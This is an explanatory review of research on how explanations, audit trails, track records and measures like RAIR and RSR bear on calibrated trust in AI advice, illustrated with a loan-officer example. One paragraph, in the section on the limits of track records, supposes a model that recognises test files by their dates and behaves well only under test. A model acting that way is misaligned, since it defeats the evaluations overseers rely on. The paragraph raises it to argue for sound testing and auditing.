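# Explanations, audit trails and dialogue as grounds for trusting AI systems

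## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and how is trust measured?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on the system when a wrong output could harm them. Psychologists and engineers studied trust in autopilots, alarms and other automation well before machine learning became common. Lee and See argued in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that trust guides people's use of a machine when the machine is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it completely. Most AI systems now in use are that complex. A bank employee or a doctor who acts on a model's output usually cannot follow the computation behind it, and often has little time to check the output.

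Designers and regulators often propose three ways to make people trust AI systems: interfaces that explain outputs, logs that record what a system did, and conversation in which people question or correct the system. These features can raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike, or they can make trust more accurate by helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Only more accurate trust protects people from bad outputs, and a study that measures just the overall level of trust will not detect it.

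### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose a loan officer reads each application, and an AI system then advises her whether the applicant is creditworthy. If she follows bad advice, she may lend to someone who defaults or turn away someone who would have repaid. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) uses credit scoring to explain what trust requires. The officer must be vulnerable, meaning that she sees a bad loan as undesirable and possible. She must also expect the system to do what she is counting on it to do. On this account, if she tries the system on made-up files with nothing at stake, she is not trusting it, even if she likes its answers.

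Trusting a system also always means trusting it to do something in particular. The officer may trust the system to predict defaults but not to treat applicants of different backgrounds equally. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found the same split in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. 65% had faith in the technical ability of AI systems, but only 52% thought them safe and ethically sound.

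Trust is the officer's attitude towards the system, while trustworthiness is the system's actual tendency to do what she trusts it to do, whatever anyone believes about it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) uses human cases to show that either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her. People also withhold trust from competent and honest speakers because of prejudice about gender or race. At the bank, the officer may trust a poor system because its screen looks polished, while a colleague may ignore an accurate one after seeing it make one memorable mistake.

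Overtrust means trusting a system more than its trustworthiness supports. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, so it depends on the kind of case and not just on average reliability. If a system predicts very well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed, an officer who trusts it moderately on every file may have the right level of trust on average but trust it too little for salaried applicants and too much for the self-employed.

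A person's trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring a person's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If the trust came from a polished interface, it will stay the same when a worse model is swapped in.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or acting on it. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Trust tends to increase reliance, but each can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option. A client who does trust the adviser may also conclude that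 a particular piece of advice is wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise distinguishes accepting vulnerability (trust) from acting on advice (reliance), and cites earlier findings that people accept AI advice despite reservations about the system.

Many philosophers would object to speaking of trust in AI at all. As Durán and Pozzi explain, philosophers usually define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment from the trusted party. That factor is why a friend who reveals a secret has betrayed us, while a car that fails to start is only a disappointment. On this view, if software cannot have the extra factor, nobody can strictly speaking trust an AI system. Experimenters mostly set the dispute aside. To study loan officers and radiologists, they need only a thinner notion of trust, in which a person who could lose something expects the system to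 perform. They can then ask whether that expectation is accurate.

### Explanations, audit trails and dialogue

In this field, an explanation is information about why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Four forms are common, and the loan example can illustrate each.

- A feature attribution scores how strongly each item in the file, such as income or credit history, pushed the output towards approval or refusal.
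- A counterfactual names a change that would have reversed the output, for instance a loan smaller by a stated amount.
- An example-based explanation shows past applicants with similar files and what became of their loans.
- A written reason is a sentence or paragraph of ordinary prose.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) built the first two into a loan-approval task. They also let participants edit the applicant's profile and see what the model would then predict.

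Most such explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a method or model separate from the original computation produces them afterwards, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. For one condition, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used explanations from ChatGPT, which was given the verdict that a review was genuine or deceptive and asked to explain why in under 50 words. Text produced this way may be sensible and still have nothing to do with how a classifier reached its verdict. An explanation's faithfulness is how far it describes what actually caused the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

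The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. A small decision tree might check whether the applicant has a credit history, then whether their income exceeds some multiple of the repayment, and then give its answer. The officer can follow these steps without a separate explanation. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that a reader also needs some prior idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. Without that, a layperson can follow every branch of a tree built for an expert problem and be no better able to judge whether it deserves trust.

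An audit trail is a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, actions and approvals, kept so that others can reconstruct what happened. For a loan, it might include the file as the system received it, the model version, the system's advice and the loan officer's final decision. Dialogic feedback is a two-way exchange between the user and the system. The officer might ask why the system advised refusal, or tell it that the income figure is out of date, and the system answers or changes its advice. In one version of the experiment by He and colleagues, participants typed questions in their own words to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

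People can base their trust in an AI system on explanations of how it reaches its outputs (transparency-based trust) or on its record of results, such as test scores and past outcomes (performance-based trust).

### Questionnaires and behaviour

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. Gillespie and colleagues instead asked how willing people were to rely on a system's output and to share personal information with it, which is closer to the definition of trust as accepted vulnerability.

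Respondents may not separate these ideas as researchers do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants used separate sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A trust score collected this way may measure little more than how accurate people think a prediction is.

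In the same experiment, Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between each participant's trust ratings and the system's actual performance on the cases that participant had seen. An officer who gives an average rating of 70 out of 100 to a system that is right 55% of the time would be 15 points too trusting. This measure assumes that a trust rating of 70 and an accuracy of 70% are the same quantity, which is not obviously true.

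Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, with no risk and no real need for help, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They want studies of trust to use tasks that take considerable effort and could have a bad outcome.

The other approach is to watch what people do. The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. Behaviour corresponds only loosely to questionnaire answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, two groups that saw different screens gave almost identical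 trust ratings, 4.45 and 4.40, although one group more often adopted the AI's answer when it was right to do so.

Some of this gap follows from the definitions. An officer may follow advice she distrusts because she has forty files to clear by evening, or overrule a system she trusts because she knows the applicant's employer. Her decision also depends on how confident she is in her own judgement. The measures differ in scale too, since a questionnaire at the end of a session yields one number for dozens of separate decisions. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues found a similar gap outside the laboratory. Only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, yet two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different questions put to different groups, but it suggests that low trust should not be taken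 as a sign of caution.

### The two-stage experiment

Agreement with an AI system's advice is a flawed measure of reliance. If a loan officer approves a loan after the system recommends approval, she may have relied on the advice, or she may have been going to approve the loan anyway. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know what she would have decided without the advice.

The standard solution borrows from older research on how people take advice from each other. The participant studies a case and commits to a decision, sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and then decides again. In the loan task of He and colleagues, participants read a profile with eleven items for each of ten applicants, chose between "credit worthy" and "not credit worthy", saw the AI's prediction, and could then change their minds.

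Schemmer and colleagues derived two measures from this design, and both use only the cases in which the participant and the AI at first disagreed. When the two already agree, they argue, nobody can tell whom the participant is relying on. The first measure is relative AI reliance, or RAIR:

RAIR = cases in which the person rightly switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

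The second is relative self-reliance, or RSR:

RSR = cases in which the person rightly kept their own answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and neither is much use without the other. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both. Schemmer and colleagues regard a perfect score on both as a theoretical limit, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that anyone could spot.

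In their own experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. At that rate the model would make about two errors in 16 reviews, too few to compute a stable RSR, so the researchers picked reviews on which it was wrong half the time. Participants received outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case) on two practice reviews but not on the 16 that counted. They therefore encountered errors far more often than users of that model normally would, and had little chance to find this out.

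### A worked example with 100 loans

An invented case shows why agreement can mislead. The officer handles 100 applications in two stages. The AI is right on 70 of them, and her first decisions are right on 65. One version of her screen shows only the AI's advice, and another adds a feature that is supposed to build trust. The applications and her first decisions are the same with both versions, and she never changes a first decision that matches the AI's advice.

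| Officer's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Final decisions matching the AI, bare advice | Final decisions matching the AI, added feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 | 88 |

With the added feature, agreement rises from 76% to 88%, and a vendor could fairly announce that the feature increases reliance on the system. RAIR also rises, from 0.40 (8/20) to 0.70 (14/20). But RSR falls from 0.80 to 0.40, because the officer keeps her own correct answer in only 6 of the 15 cases where the AI is wrong, down from 12 with the advice alone.

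Her final accuracy is 70% both times (50 + 8 + 12, then 50 + 14 + 6), because the six extra mistakes she now accepts cancel the six extra corrections. The AI would also have scored 70% without her. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate, judged by performance, only when person and AI together beat either one alone, so neither version of the screen qualifies. Despite the equal accuracy, the added feature costs the bank money if most of the AI's wrong advice is to approve people who will default. He and colleagues observed a similar shift in reliance when they added explanation interfaces, with agreement rising from 74% to at least 85% and RSR falling from 0.57 to 0.29 or lower.

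### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures to judge whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used a procedure with two or more stages, so that design is now close to standard, but researchers have not settled on which measures to report. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 the agreement fraction.

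The variety reflects three views of what appropriate reliance is. Ten studies took what the reviewers call the traditional view, that people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Ten followed Schemmer's approach and considered only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. The remaining two classified every combination of first decision, advice and final decision by whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

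The choice changes the results. In the loan example, under the traditional view, the 15 files on which both the officer and the AI were wrong count as overreliance. By that measure, she follows wrong advice in 18 of 30 cases with the bare screen and 24 of 30 with the added feature, a rise from 60% to 80%. If overreliance means only switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, the rate rises from 20% to 60%. Two papers could each report a different one of these results as "overreliance" and both be correct, so it is risky to compare percentages across studies without checking the denominators.

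Twenty of the 22 studies in the review recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Most tasks had a fixed right answer and a small set of options, which suits loan decisions better than drafted contracts or long chatbot answers. Even a bank would struggle to compute RAIR and RSR on its real lending, because it would have to make officers commit to a decision before they saw the advice, and it would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

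## Should trust rest on a system's results or on insight into how it works?

The loan officer might have performance-based trust in the advice system because most of the applicants it recommended last year have kept up their repayments. She might have transparency-based trust because she knows it compares income with repayments and ignores postcodes. There can be grounds for one kind of trust without the other, because a system may get excellent results with a method nobody would approve of, or give poor advice despite using a sensible one.

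Lee and See sorted the information that supports trust in automation into three kinds. Performance is what a machine does, including how reliably it has achieved its operator's goals. Process is how it operates and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that job. People also infer one kind from another. An officer who has seen steady results may conclude that the method is sound, and one who has studied the method may be able to estimate how often it will fail.

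Lee and See concluded that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but volatile when it has only one. An officer who knows only a system's record has little basis for interpreting a run of bad advice. If she also understands its method, she can ask whether the run was bad luck or came from a type of applicant that the method handles poorly.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI models, calling trust extrinsic when it comes from a model's observed behaviour and intrinsic when it comes from its reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses (extrinsic) or cites respectable studies for her claims (intrinsic).

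According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A clear, convincing explanation that misdescribes the model therefore does not produce intrinsic trust, and post-hoc methods carry a real risk of giving such explanations.

Users can judge an explanation with only a modest prior idea of good reasoning. A patient only has to know that the studies a doctor cites are respectable and support what the doctor says; she does not have to understand them. Someone who reads a text classifier's explanation can catch one kind of fault by knowing that the number of commas should not matter, even if they know little else about the task. But users' ideas of good reasoning can also be wrong. A loan officer who believes that people in certain jobs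 never repay would gain confidence in a model that reflected her prejudice, and might lose confidence in one that used a valid signal she had never considered.

Extrinsic trust is really trust in the evaluation, which can be flawed. A bank that trusts a model because of its test score assumes that the recorded answers are correct, that the test cases resemble the applicants it will see, that conditions have not changed much since, and that the score measures what the bank cares about. A bank can learn little about equal treatment from overall accuracy, for example, so to check for discrimination it needs to compare the model's performance on large, representative samples of each group. Testing on live data makes the cases realistic, but the bank cannot choose which cases turn up.

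### A model that is right half the time

Insight can be useful even when a model's overall results are poor. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right in 50% of cases on a task with two possible answers, no better than a coin toss. Its overall results give no reason to trust it, but if an explanation revealed a pattern in its errors, users might be able to tell when to trust its answers.

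Invented figures show how much difference this could make. A bank has 100 salaried applicants and 100 self-employed ones. The model judges 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed correctly, and the loan officer working alone judges 65% of each group correctly.

| Policy | Salaried, right | Self-employed, right | Total right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 90 | 10 | 100 (50%) |
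| Officer decides alone | 65 | 65 | 130 (65%) |
| Follow the model for salaried, officer decides for self-employed | 90 | 65 | 155 (77.5%) |
| Follow the model for salaried, do the opposite for self-employed | 90 | 90 | 180 (90%) |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the officer's knowledge of when to follow it changes. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

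The example does not quite show that anyone needs to look inside the model. The bank could have found the same pattern by splitting its records by type of employment. Jacovi and colleagues note that well-calibrated confidence scores could have a similar effect, since the officer could follow the model when its confidence was high. Looking inside helps more when nobody has thought to split the records that way, or the bank has no records yet for the group in question.

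Commenting on this argument, Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a user's ability to spot errors at best makes their use of the algorithm more reliable, but does not make the algorithm itself more accurate or reliable. In the loan example, the officer and model together reach 90%, while the model alone stays at 50%.

The case for insight is stronger when the record itself is misleading. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk. Caruana and colleagues found in 2015 that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and so as less likely to need hospital care. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians tend to assume that such a model compares patients who received the same care, and this one did not. If hospitals treat asthma patients more intensively, those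 patients will do well, and a model trained on the records will rate them low-risk. A hospital that sent them home because of that rating would take away the care that had kept them safe. More test cases from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the model's accuracy, whereas a doctor who saw how asthma affected its predictions could have spotted the problem immediately.

### The case for relying on results

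Some philosophers nevertheless argue that people can be justified in trusting a system whose workings they cannot follow. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) makes the argument for computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computation is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. Most scientific computing is opaque to every human being, because people have limited time and mental capacity.
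2. If surveying the steps were the only way to justify a belief in the result, nobody would be justified in believing most computed results, and there would be little point in running simulations at all.
3. There is another way. According to process reliabilism, a theory developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs.
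4. A person is therefore justified in believing a computed result if the computation is a reliable process.
5. People can find out whether it is reliable from evidence outside the computation, provided that this evidence is reliable too.

Reliability here means a lasting tendency to succeed, and a track record matters as evidence of that tendency. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

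Goldman's theory does not require people to show that a process is reliable before they rely on it. Durán and Formanek do require people to show that their evidence of the process's reliability is itself reliable, because scientists worry about whether their checks are any good. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, needs randomly distributed starting positions, so nobody should trust it if the random-number generator is faulty. Each check may therefore need a further check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

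They list four sources of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

- Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its outputs with the real world.
- Robustness analysis examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or is just an artefact of how someone built it.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows which techniques have worked in earlier systems.
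- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of the people who build and assess the system. Durán and Formanek consider it weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against basing trust on insight into how a system works. If a black-box system calculates chemotherapy doses and a second program explains them, doctors have to trust the explainer. If the explainer is also a complex algorithm, they cannot follow its workings either. This objection seems right about complex explainers but is weaker against a model simple enough to read directly, which needs no explainer. Durán and Jongsma respond that insisting on such models might defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it would depends on how much accuracy a simple model would lose on the task, which hospitals can measure.

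### Why accuracy is not enough, even for reliabilists

Durán uses a notorious example to argue that, under computational reliabilism, a high test score alone does not justify trusting a system. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. It scored 0.954 on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure for classifiers on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

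The score means that the network would rank a random photo of a criminal above a random photo of a non-criminal about 95% of the time. Durán treats it as the share of photos the network classified correctly. This mistake doesn't affect his main point, which is that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the classifier had no connection to any established knowledge about crime. Developers can also artificially raise accuracy by choosing the data and tuning the model. Durán doubts that the network would have done as well on a larger and more varied set of faces.

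Durán therefore groups the indicators into three types. The first covers technical performance, including accuracy, and the second covers whether the system builds on sound scientific concepts and theories. The third is social and covers whether the relevant experts accept the outputs after debate. For example, the search system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It drew on established biology and used a well-tested search method, but other researchers then warned that the drug could endanger patients with weak immune systems. The team behind the finding accepted limits on where the system was reliable. Durán concedes that he has no general method for weighing conflicting indicators.

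This broader view handles the face classifier well, but it blurs the distinction between relying on results and relying on insight. A reviewer can reject the network for lacking any basis in criminology only if she knows that it judges people by their facial features, which is a fact about how it works. Durán and Jongsma even suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators. Ferrario and Loi note some confusion in their paper, which describes transparency both as not always necessary and as necessary but insufficient. The most defensible version of reliabilism seems to be that people don't need a step-by-step account of each output but do need to know a fair amount about a system's design.

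Another difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which cases count. In the invented loan example, the model is right for 90% of salaried applicants, 10% of the self-employed and 50% of all applicants. Durán asks for true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", but the model's record does not show which range is appropriate for a self-employed baker with a salaried husband. Some understanding of why the model fails on the self-employed would help.

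### Reliable advice and justified decisions

Even if these problems were solved and the bank had good grounds to believe its model, the bank might still not be justified in refusing someone a loan. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that a reliable process can justify a belief without an explanation. An expert bird-watcher can know that she is looking at a particular flycatcher without being able to describe how her brain recognised it, and they see no reason to hold a good image classifier to a higher standard.

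They argue that decisions that change people's lives also need moral justification. The people affected must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must be answerable for it. Courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release prisoners. However accurate the score is, a prisoner cannot tell the scoring model about extenuating circumstances, and the score only shows how often people in a similar statistical group are rearrested.

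The objection is less damaging to reliabilism than the title suggests. Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for action. In their example, an algorithm detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can believe the prediction, and its reliability does not determine which of them is right.

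The objection is also not an argument for basing trust on transparency. An applicant might understand every branch of the decision tree that refused her and still have nobody to appeal to. Smart and colleagues recommend building human procedures for challenge and accountability around whatever model an institution uses, and do not ask for a more readable model.

### Where a track record runs out

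A system's record has limits even as a guide to what the system will do next, and the most familiar is that conditions change. Smart and colleagues note that image models can be accurate on pictures like those in their training set but brittle on real-world scenes, so they advise institutions to keep checking whether a model still fits the population it serves. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best judgement.

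Rare disasters are harder to rule out from a system's results, because the record may contain none. High average accuracy does not rule them out either, since a dosing system can give the right dose 99.8% of the time and still kill people. If a harmful error has probability *p* on each case, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 3/*n*. So if a hospital tests a dosing system on 1,000 past patients and finds no dangerous dose, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no dangerous dose.

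Durán acknowledges that some errors are too infrequent to affect a reliability score but serious enough to matter. He also discusses Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults gave patients radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software adequately, its error messages were cryptic, and it lacked backup mechanisms to prevent a software failure from becoming a catastrophe. An engineer reading the design could have noticed the missing backup on the first day, whereas someone relying on treatment records would have learned of it only after a patient was hurt. Knowing how a system works may be the only way to anticipate rare and severe failures before they cause harm.

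Trusting a system on its record also means assuming that it behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. Suppose all of the bank's test files carry last year's dates. A model with access to the dates could give good advice on those files and different advice on live ones, either by design or because its training happened to produce that pattern. Adding more test files with the same dates would not help. Jacovi and colleagues state the general requirement that a test deserves trust only if a model cannot pass it without the ability in question. To meet this requirement, the bank would have to use test files that the model cannot distinguish from real applications, audit live decisions, or find out what the model is responding to.

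### What people respond to in experiments

None of this shows what people base their trust on. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how people combine a model's advertised accuracy with the accuracy they observe. With advice from a model, participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Halfway through the 40 cases, they learned how accurate they and the model had been so far.

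In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some participants received no information about the model's accuracy on earlier data, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All of them saw identical predictions, and the model was right on 80% of the first 20 cases. Yin and colleagues measured the switch fraction, or how often people who disagreed with the model changed to its answer. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in this measure before participants received feedback and about 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

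Two further experiments varied the accuracy people observed. In the second experiment, with 757 new participants, stating an accuracy of 90% rather than 60% no longer had a detectable effect once people had seen the model get only 55% of its predictions right, but it still had an effect when they had seen it get all of them right. In the third, 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of its predictions right in the first half, and then everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. People followed the model more often if it had done better earlier, whatever its stated accuracy.

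In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the feedback, even when they had expected 90% or 95% accuracy and observed only 80%. This is probably because they compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model.

So people respond to results in a sensible direction, but 20 cases is a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right in about one batch in five, and a user who saw that batch would think the model was 70% accurate at best. Yin and colleagues warn that people may reject an accurate model after an unlucky start. Giving weight to personal experience makes more sense when the advertised score comes from very different data. The experiments also do not show whether trust became more accurate case by case, because the switch fraction rises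 whether people switch to right or wrong answers.

Other studies suggest that performance information is generally important, but that people may use it poorly. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in its predictions did. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made accuracy figures easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or their joint performance with it.

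When people have little information about a model's performance, they may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance in this situation depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This is a reasonable shortcut for someone whose confidence is well founded, but an officer who is confidently wrong about the self-employed would most trust a model that makes the same mistake.

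*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examined how a model's accuracy and explanations affect trust and reliance over repeated use. Participants estimated jail sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The model's accuracy was either high or low, and its explanations were either human-like or more abstract. Participants trusted and relied on the accurate model more, and their stated trust in it grew over the 20 cases. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier conference paper on this task, reports that human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but increased it when the model was accurate.

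This pattern is fairly encouraging, since the explanations raised trust where it was warranted. But it provides little evidence about the value of insight, because the experiment compared two styles of explanation, and a human-like style can make advice more appealing without giving people any more insight into how the model works.

### Trust in the people behind a system

Often a user has neither a record nor an explanation, and trusts a system because of who made it. Durán and Pozzi describe a philosophical position on which trust in AI can only be trust in its designers and developers, even when people seem to be trusting the software. The position has the advantage that designers, unlike software, can have goodwill and make commitments.

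Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward found evidence in 2018 that people care about where an algorithm comes from. According to Yin and colleagues, participants saw pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes and said which they preferred. The models differed in several randomly chosen properties. Participants generally paid most attention to the amount of training data, the algorithm's source and its stated accuracy, and less often considered how transparent the model was.

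Trusting the source can be rational. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they have assessed any particular engineer. Jacovi and colleagues similarly allow that an expert's favourable opinion can give non-experts extrinsic trust in a model. Whether the expert deserves to be believed then depends on whether they would notice a bad model and admit it. A famous company assured hospitals that Watson for Oncology was more objective and accurate than human oncologists, but journalists later reported that many of the claims were exaggerated.

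Trust also depends on more than reputation and performance. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, concludes that helping people calibrate their trust requires attention to the context in which they use a system, what the system means to them and how well it fits their needs.

Most people affected by an AI system have to rely on its user more than its developer. A loan applicant, for example, never sees the model and has to trust the officer who does. Ferrario and Loi think explanations can help here. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. An officer who uses explanations to investigate suspicious advice is monitoring the model, so on their definition she is not showing more trust in it. But her checks could give the applicant a good reason to trust the combination of officer and model. Ferrario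 and Loi call this an apparent paradox, in which the public can trust AI only if it trusts users not to trust AI completely. The strength of the applicant's reason depends on whether officers who see explanations catch more of the bad advice.

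## Do explanations raise trust, and do they improve decisions?

Individual experiments on explanations have had conflicting results, so the best guide to the usual effect is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. Pooled studies of trust show that people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. In pooled studies of decisions, AI advice helped people a good deal, but adding an explanation to the advice helped very little more.

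### Explanations and the level of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. This means that about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation) goes with variation in explainability. If both follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who find a system more explainable than average will also trust it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in the body of the paper, and "weak" seems more accurate.

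About 78% of the variation in the studies' results (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who took part. So the average could cover some settings where explainability matters a great deal to people and others where it hardly matters.

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, and Atf and Lewis describe the other 30 as qualitative, although qualitative research does not normally produce a correlation. If a loan officer rates both how understandable a system is and how much she trusts it, her two answers may agree simply because she likes the system. Trusting a system could also lead people to find its explanations clearer.

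Even a strong correlation would not show that trust had become more accurate, because it contains no information about whether the system was right. Suppose that half of the loan system's advice is right and that the officer rates her trust in each piece of advice out of 100. The bank then tries three kinds of explanation, with these invented results:

| Screen | Trust in right advice | Trust in wrong advice | Average trust |
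|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Explanations that only reassure | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Explanations that mislead | 50 | 70 | 60 |

Average trust rises by 10 points each time, but only the first kind of explanation helps the officer tell good advice from bad. Measuring how often she uses the system would not reveal this difference either. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, makes the general point that use or acceptance alone does not show whether trust is calibrated.

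A fall in trust can be desirable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers ten studies of how explanations affected clinicians' attitudes to AI systems. Trust-related attitudes improved in four studies, worsened in three and did not change in three. In two of the three studies where they worsened, the system was explaining incorrect advice, which should make a doctor suspicious. A researcher who looked only at average trust would count both results as failures.

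The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found a more favourable pattern, with explanations increasing clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. But this figure again counts only whether trust rose, without separating trust in correct outputs from trust in incorrect ones.

### What explanations add to AI advice

An experiment on how explanations affect decisions ideally has three groups: people who work alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, randomly assigned 4,302 online workers to these groups and asked them to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They found that explanations improved performance.

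If people who receive advice with an explanation do better than people working alone, the improvement may come entirely from the advice. To isolate the explanation's effect, a study has to compare them with people who saw the same advice without an explanation.

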